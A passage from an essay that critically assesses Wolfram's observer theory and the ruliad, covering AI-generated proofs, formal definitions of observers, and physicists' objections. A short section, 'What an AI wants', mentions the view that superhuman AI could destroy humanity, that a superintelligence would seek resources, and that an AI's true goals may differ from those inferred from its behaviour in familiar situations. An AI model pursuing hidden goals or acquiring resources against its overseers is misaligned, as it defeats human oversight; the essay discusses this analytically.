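A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November and, according to Rubinstein's page, it was also checked. It is less than 0.5% as long as the original, so nearly all of the first proof's length was avoidable. This is a good reason not to treat the length of an AI's proof as a sign of irreducibility. At the rate implied by Alpöge's estimate, 76,000 lines would come to roughly 1,100 readable pages, which a group of specialists could get through. Condensed code may need more explanation per line, however, which would make the total longer.

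They might still not understand it. A proof's length is a poor test of understanding, because the number of lines depends partly on how much work the software does out of sight. The proof that a·b = b·a became 800 times shorter when it reused intermediate results, but it was still not clear to anyone. *The Stanford Daily* reports a better test from the mathematician Terence Tao in *‘Like space aliens landing’*. He proposes asking whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. The questions matter because a speaker could memorise the talk.

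Some philosophers and mathematicians separate correctness from understanding even more sharply. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as knowledge. The writer and former mathematician David Bessis worries, according to Physics World, that mathematicians may gain less insight from proofs checked in Lean because people cannot always follow them. Litt (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding can deepen even as the production of interesting mathematics depends on it less. But that will take work, and Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians' work should now include interpreting AI-generated results.

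It would help to know exactly what an interpreter between humans and AIs has to convey. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) calls on mathematicians to define "concept" as precisely as Euclid defined proof, including how people or machines discover concepts, compress them and move them from one setting to another. Wolfram's comparison of concepts to particles is suggestive but does not provide such a definition.

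### What an AI wants

Knowing what a powerful AI will try to do is more urgent than understanding an unexplained theorem. In a 2024 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, Wolfram resisted describing AIs in terms of what they want, which is the usual way of framing the question. He accepted that one individual can outwit another, and that people can observe someone preferring one outcome to another. But he doubted that such observations amount to an objective theory of intelligence or value.

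The doubt fits Wolfram's wider views. If a storm's computation is as sophisticated as a brain's, that sophistication cannot be what gives the brain purposes. In 2025 he suggested that people's firm belief in purpose may come from how brains narrow everything to a single stream of decisions. He wrote that without a task such as producing the next token, a neural network would just be "doing computation", with no obvious mind-like purpose. Current chatbots have such a task and a single stream of output, so by this account they are better candidates for having purposes than a storm.

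One published reply to Wolfram disputes an unstated premise it attributes to him, that only theories without mental terms can be objectively true. People constantly predict what others will do by asking what they themselves would do in the same position. They agree on many of these predictions and rely on them successfully, so according to the reply, there is no reason to treat theories about minds as less legitimate than theories about matter.

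Using oneself as a model for another mind works best when that mind is like one's own. According to the reply, nobody could model a superintelligence as a copy of a person. We should expect to predict only that it would observe the same physical world and seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources.

Observer theory can be used to defend describing machines in mental terms, even if their minds don't resemble ours. Saying that a chess program wants to win treats a huge number of different games as equivalent because they all end in its victory. A weaker player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The description therefore lets the player predict the result of a process they can't follow. Wolfram accepts temperature as a similar summary of the motion of many molecules, even though no single molecule has a temperature.

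Picking the right goal is harder. If "even" is paired with "on" and "odd" with "off", the majority device and the even-or-odd device give matching reports for 1,276 of the 2,048 sensor patterns. A tester who tried only those patterns would wrongly conclude that the devices were doing the same thing, because their reports differ for the other 772. People who infer an AI's goals from its behaviour in familiar situations run the same risk, because a different goal could have produced the same behaviour in those situations.

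## Attempts to make the theory precise, and the objections to it

Wolfram calls his work in *Observer Theory* "just the beginning". He wants someone to catalogue the many thousands of kinds of sensors and measuring devices and work out how each one merges states. He also thinks a general theory needs a more formal notion of an observer, and suggests using category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them.

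Wolfram admits that any formal notion of an observer has to deal with a circularity. In an observer, many outside states lead to the same internal state, but someone has to decide which internal states count as the same. No two brain states match atom for atom, so anyone who classes two of them as seeing a cat is already ignoring differences, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. The observer's persistence through time raises the same problem, because it also depends on treating different states as one.

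Part of the problem is easy to fix, because mathematicians have an exact test for Wolfram's question of whether two networks with the same pattern of connections are the same. They have no such test for whether two patterns of neural firing are similar enough to be one thought.

### Can size break the circle?

Wolfram responds by describing observers like us in more detail, especially their size. He calls the indivisible elements of the ruliad "emes". A person contains enough emes for stable averages to form, but few enough to occupy only a tiny part of the ruliad. He suggests that this size is in effect a constant of nature for the universe as we perceive it.

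Size does help explain why some ways of merging states are more stable than others. In the invented example of eleven on-off sensors, flipping one sensor at random changes whether most are on about one time in four. With 1,001 sensors, it does so only about one time in forty. But every flip changes whether the number of sensors that are on is even or odd, however many sensors there are. A large system with parts that keep changing can therefore keep a steady record of the majority, but not of whether the number is even.

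But many different averages are stable, and an observer's size does not determine which one to use. Measuring that size also requires knowing which emes belong to the observer from one moment to the next, which brings back the question of persistence. The size is also a guess. In his February 2026 essay on metaphysics, Wolfram suggests there might be 10³⁰⁰ atoms of space in a person and 10⁴⁰⁰ in the universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ times a person's volume. If atoms of space are equally dense everywhere, the figures for the universe imply about 10³²⁰ in a person, a hundred billion billion times his estimate.

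Wolfram also says people assume that they stay in one place from moment to moment, that they are free to choose which experiments to do, and that they can think about one thing separately from the rest. He hopes a fuller list of such assumptions will explain more of physics. For this to work, researchers would have to identify the assumptions independently of the laws they are meant to explain. Otherwise, they could keep adding assumptions until they got the right law.

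Probability theorists have a more promising way to define sameness, based on what happens next. They call a grouping of states lumpable if the next group can be predicted as well from the current group as from the exact state. Suppose one of the eleven sensors, chosen at random, flips at every step. The even-or-odd report then alternates, so the present report is enough to predict the next one. The majority report fails the test, because a vote of six to five might change at the next step and a vote of nine to two cannot. The test does not require an observer to judge which states are alike. It is not enough on its own, since putting every state in one group also passes, but it fits Wolfram's requirement that an observer's later processing should depend only on its internal states.

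In 2026 Wolfram extended this circularity to the ruliad itself. He said that equivalent states in different histories merge because any observer will treat them as the same. But these merges give the ruliad its structure, and observers are supposed to be structures within the ruliad, so the ruliad's structure and its observers now depend on each other. He could avoid this by merging identical states by definition. In the multiplication example, the two routes to 6 reach the same number whether or not anyone observes them.

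### Formal versions

A few months before Wolfram's essay appeared, Rickles and colleagues defined the ruliad as the collection of all computational universes, one for each rule or set of rules. An observer has a "frame" that gives it access to some of these universes. They describe the observer as a kind of idempotent filter, which turns a large set of inputs into a much smaller set of outputs and changes nothing if applied a second time. Rounding to the nearest whole number is an example. Rickles and colleagues prove no theorems and offer no test, and they think nobody should expect direct predictions from a theory this fundamental.

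Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) define an observer more exactly in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*. Their "minimal observer" has sets of internal states, inputs and outputs. One rule determines the next state from the current state and the input, and another determines the output from the state. A boundary separates the observer from its surroundings, and its outputs must affect its later inputs. A thermostat is a minimal observer because it senses cold and switches on the heater, which changes what it senses next. An electron is not, because it has no internal mechanism that updates in response to measurements.

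This definition leaves out the merging of states, which is Wolfram's central idea. The formal thermostat has two inputs, "cold" and "hot", and each leads to its own internal state. The sensor merges many temperatures into "cold", but it does so before the definition applies. The definition also requires an observer to act, which Wolfram's does not, so it would exclude a seismograph that only records earthquakes.

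In the paper, two observers are equivalent if renaming the states, inputs and outputs of one gives exactly the rules of the other. The paper's one theorem is that this relation behaves like equality: every observer is equivalent to itself, the order of the two makes no difference, and two observers equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. The proof is correct, but the same result holds for almost any mathematical structure. The definition is also too broad. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room only when it is already hot, counts as equivalent to a normal one, since swapping the labels "cold" and "hot" turns one into the other.

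Elshatlawy and colleagues also propose a measure of an observer's complexity, which they say is always at least log 2. Their proof sketch shows only that it cannot fall below zero. They do not give a formula for one of the measure's two terms, which is supposed to subtract redundancy.

Elshatlawy and colleagues intend the framework to cover algorithms, robots and AI agents as well as people. They treat a neural network in training as a system that observes its own errors, and they ask who is responsible if an AI system changes what data it collects or how it acts. A chatbot would presumably qualify as a minimal observer, since its replies affect what the user writes next. But a thermostat qualifies too, so meeting the definition reveals little about the chatbot's mind. Elshatlawy and colleagues answer that simple observers are the building blocks of complex ones. They propose no experiment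 that could count against the definition.

In *Observer Theory and the Ruliad*, Senchal (2025) takes up the suggestion of category theory and treats an observer as a functor, a mapping that carries over both things and the relations between them, from the ruliad to the part of it that the observer can access. Computing capacity, persistence and relevance determine what the observer can access. Senchal divides this accessible part into four domains, covering physical states, goals, symbols and loosely constrained patterns, and defines the felt quality of experience as the total information an observer integrates across them. The proofs in the appendix can show that the model's definitions are consistent with one another, but not that experience consists of this total.

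Senchal offers testable hypotheses, including that more integration across domains goes with richer experience, and that activities that cross domains, such as art and meditation, produce distinct patterns of connectivity in the brain. Researchers could look for such patterns, but many other theories would also predict some. In a hostile blog post, *Response to Sam Senchal's article*, Sweet argues that the framework makes no new predictions.

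*RuliadTrotter*, a smaller project, comes closer to something researchers could measure. It is a program that imitates a mathematician with limited computing power. It starts from a set of axioms and explores what follows from them, using only a limited number of equivalences. Running it with different limits would show which proofs observers with those limits can find. So far its examples come from the axioms of semigroups and monoids, two simple algebraic structures.

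Much of this work comes from people with ties to Wolfram's organisations. Two of the 2023 paper's three authors listed Wolfram Research among their affiliations. In 2025 Elshatlawy listed it again, and Arsiwalla listed the Wolfram Institute. The institute also includes Senchal's paper among its publications. The work is therefore not independent support for the theory, though these ties are no reason to dismiss it.

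### Objections to the ruliad

Natal (2024) argues in *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* that observer theory commits Wolfram to a radical view of knowledge, in which what is true depends on the observer. The truth of his claim that the ruliad exists would then also depend on the observer, and he would have no neutral standpoint from which to assert it. Natal still thinks Wolfram's network models should replace older models in physics and will probably gain experimental support, though the theory is so broad that it may be hard to refute by experiment.

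Rickles and colleagues are much more sympathetic to Wolfram, but they make nearly the same point. Wolfram has called the ruliad the "actual stuff" that everything is made of. They reply that nobody can step outside every observer's point of view to check this, and they call the claim speculative metaphysics.

Wolfram's 2026 essay contains a partial answer. He argues that the ruliad exists necessarily as an abstract object, because the definition of computation determines what all possible computations produce, just as the definitions of 1 and + determine that 1 + 1 = 2. This suggests that the ruliad is well defined, but many well-defined mathematical objects do not describe the physical world. Wolfram accepts that it is "ultimately just a hypothesis" that the ruliad does.

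Natal also objects that Wolfram confuses what could exist with what does, and takes observers like us as a brute fact. As of 2026, Wolfram holds that "actual" has no absolute meaning, and that observers compare their experiences and treat as real whatever they can agree on. Such agreement requires many similar observers, which he thinks depends on things that copy themselves, as living organisms do. This may explain why people agree that a table is real, but it assumes that they already have experiences. Wolfram expects that someone could calculate how common observers are in the ruliad, but says that nobody yet knows how, so for now the theory assumes that they exist.

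Wolfram describes one way the hypothesis could be wrong. The universe might perform hypercomputation, meaning computations that would take an ordinary computer infinitely many steps. But he expects that observers in such a universe would perceive the same laws of physics, which would make this failure undetectable.

### Are the laws of physics derived or built in?

The best-known criticisms from physicists date from May 2020, before Wolfram had introduced the ruliad. In *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram's 'Theory of Everything'* (Becker, 2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the framework an "infinitely flexible philosophy" that could accommodate almost any result after the fact. In the same article, Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, said that the successes Wolfram claimed were "at best, qualitative". Aaronson's criticism applies even more strongly to the ruliad, which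 contains every possible rule.

Rickles and colleagues say such complaints are misplaced, because the ruliad contains physical theories and is not itself one. They compare the physicist to a librarian in a library of every possible book. But this largely concedes Aaronson's point, since such a library holds the correct theory along with every incorrect one, and physicists were already trying to tell them apart.

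Wolfram makes the stronger claim that every observer like us must find the same core laws. That would be a major result if he could derive the laws without assuming them. Science News' *Stephen Wolfram’s hypergraph project aims for a fundamental theory of physics* explains how the models are supposed to reproduce relativity. In these models, a moving object cuts through the network at an angle, which puts more distance between its updates, so its time runs slower. The speed of light is the maximum rate at which information can spread through the network.

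A commenter in the online discussion *is this viable physics* argues that the derivation of special relativity assumes its conclusion. The commenter says that a technical paper on the models places the network of events on a lattice that already has the geometry of special relativity, so relativity would come from the lattice rather than the network. This is a forum comment, not a published rebuttal, but a derivation would have to avoid assuming relativity in this way.

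The idea of getting spacetime from a network of causes has some basis in relativity, where knowing which events can influence which others is enough to work out the geometry of spacetime, apart from its scale at each point. But most possible networks look nothing like a smooth spacetime, so Wolfram has to show that his do. A year into the project, he wrote that behaviour matching general relativity emerges "with certain assumptions". In 2026 he still said of deriving the core laws that "we don't yet know all the details".

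### Compression under another name

Even if the physics fails, an account of observing could still be useful. But scientists already have many names for reducing many states to a few. Wolfram lists more than a dozen of them in *Observer Theory*, including lossy compression and coarse graining, the physicist's term for describing a system by its large-scale features. He says he is interested in how real senses and instruments do this, rather than in how to describe it mathematically.

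Some older theories are more exact than Wolfram's. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, has a formula for how far data can be compressed at a given rate of errors, and observer theory has no comparable formula. For example, a long series of random on-off readings normally takes one bit per reading, but half a bit is enough if errors in 11 per cent of the readings are acceptable.

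In rate-distortion theory, however, the user must specify which errors matter. Losing the colour of a cat's fur might be harmless to one observer and serious for another. Explaining why an observer keeps some distinctions and drops others would be a real advance. So far, Wolfram mostly says that what the observer keeps must fit into a finite mind.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has debated Wolfram, has a more specific answer. According to his free energy principle, a mind has a model of what it expects to sense and tries to keep its surprise low. If the model gave an event a probability of 1/8, the event carries 3 bits of surprise, because 1/8 is 2⁻³. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the mind minimises free energy, which is the surprise plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs about what caused the sensation. It can do this by changing its beliefs or by acting on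 the world. Such an observer should keep the distinctions that help it predict.

Rickles and colleagues suggest combining the two accounts, so that an observer looks for the simplest states or computations in the ruliad. But they think Friston's principle would presumably have to be added to Wolfram's theory as an extra rule rather than derived from it.

Part of Friston's account applies directly to AI, since training a language model to predict text means lowering the average surprise of the next token. After training, an ordinary chatbot doesn't adjust its network or select its replies to keep surprise low, so it fits the account less well than an animal does. Critics also complain that, with a suitable choice of model, almost any behaviour can count as minimising free energy. Friston's principle may therefore be as flexible as Wolfram's framework.

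### Which claims about AI need the ruliad?

Much of what Wolfram says about AI depends only on the ordinary idea that a finite system compresses its inputs. A network with different senses or tasks from ours is likely to keep different distinctions, and some of its categories will have no name in any human language. Two minds that discard different details will not fully understand each other. Researchers can investigate these claims by studying networks. In 2026 Wolfram described the image generator's space of possibilities as a tiny corner of the ruliad, but his experiment would have produced the same pictures even if the ruliad did not exist.

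Some of Wolfram's other claims, including his expectation that people could translate an alien mind only in part, depend on computational irreducibility and the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He appeals to the ruliad to argue that a translator must exist in principle, but the standard result that universal computers can simulate each other would support that conclusion equally well.

Wolfram does need to take the ruliad literally to say that every mind has a position in it and that translation between minds gets harder with distance. The idea is harmless as a metaphor, but researchers can already measure how similar two networks are without it. His claim that a mind spanning the whole ruliad would have no self also depends on taking the ruliad literally, but the more modest point that a finite mind must leave things out does not.

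The ruliad matters most to Wolfram's claim that any observer like us will find the same core laws of physics. If an AI counted as such an observer, he would expect it to discover those laws too. Most physicists would expect the same, simply because the AI would be studying the same universe. The two views differ over minds unlike ours, such as one with several threads of experience. Wolfram thinks such a mind might perceive quite different laws, whereas on the usual view it would describe the same laws differently. Today's AI agents could not settle the matter, because even in a team that never merged its results, each agent would read the same instruments as everyone else. Wolfram leaves the question of what laws a mind with a different kind of experience would perceive to future work.
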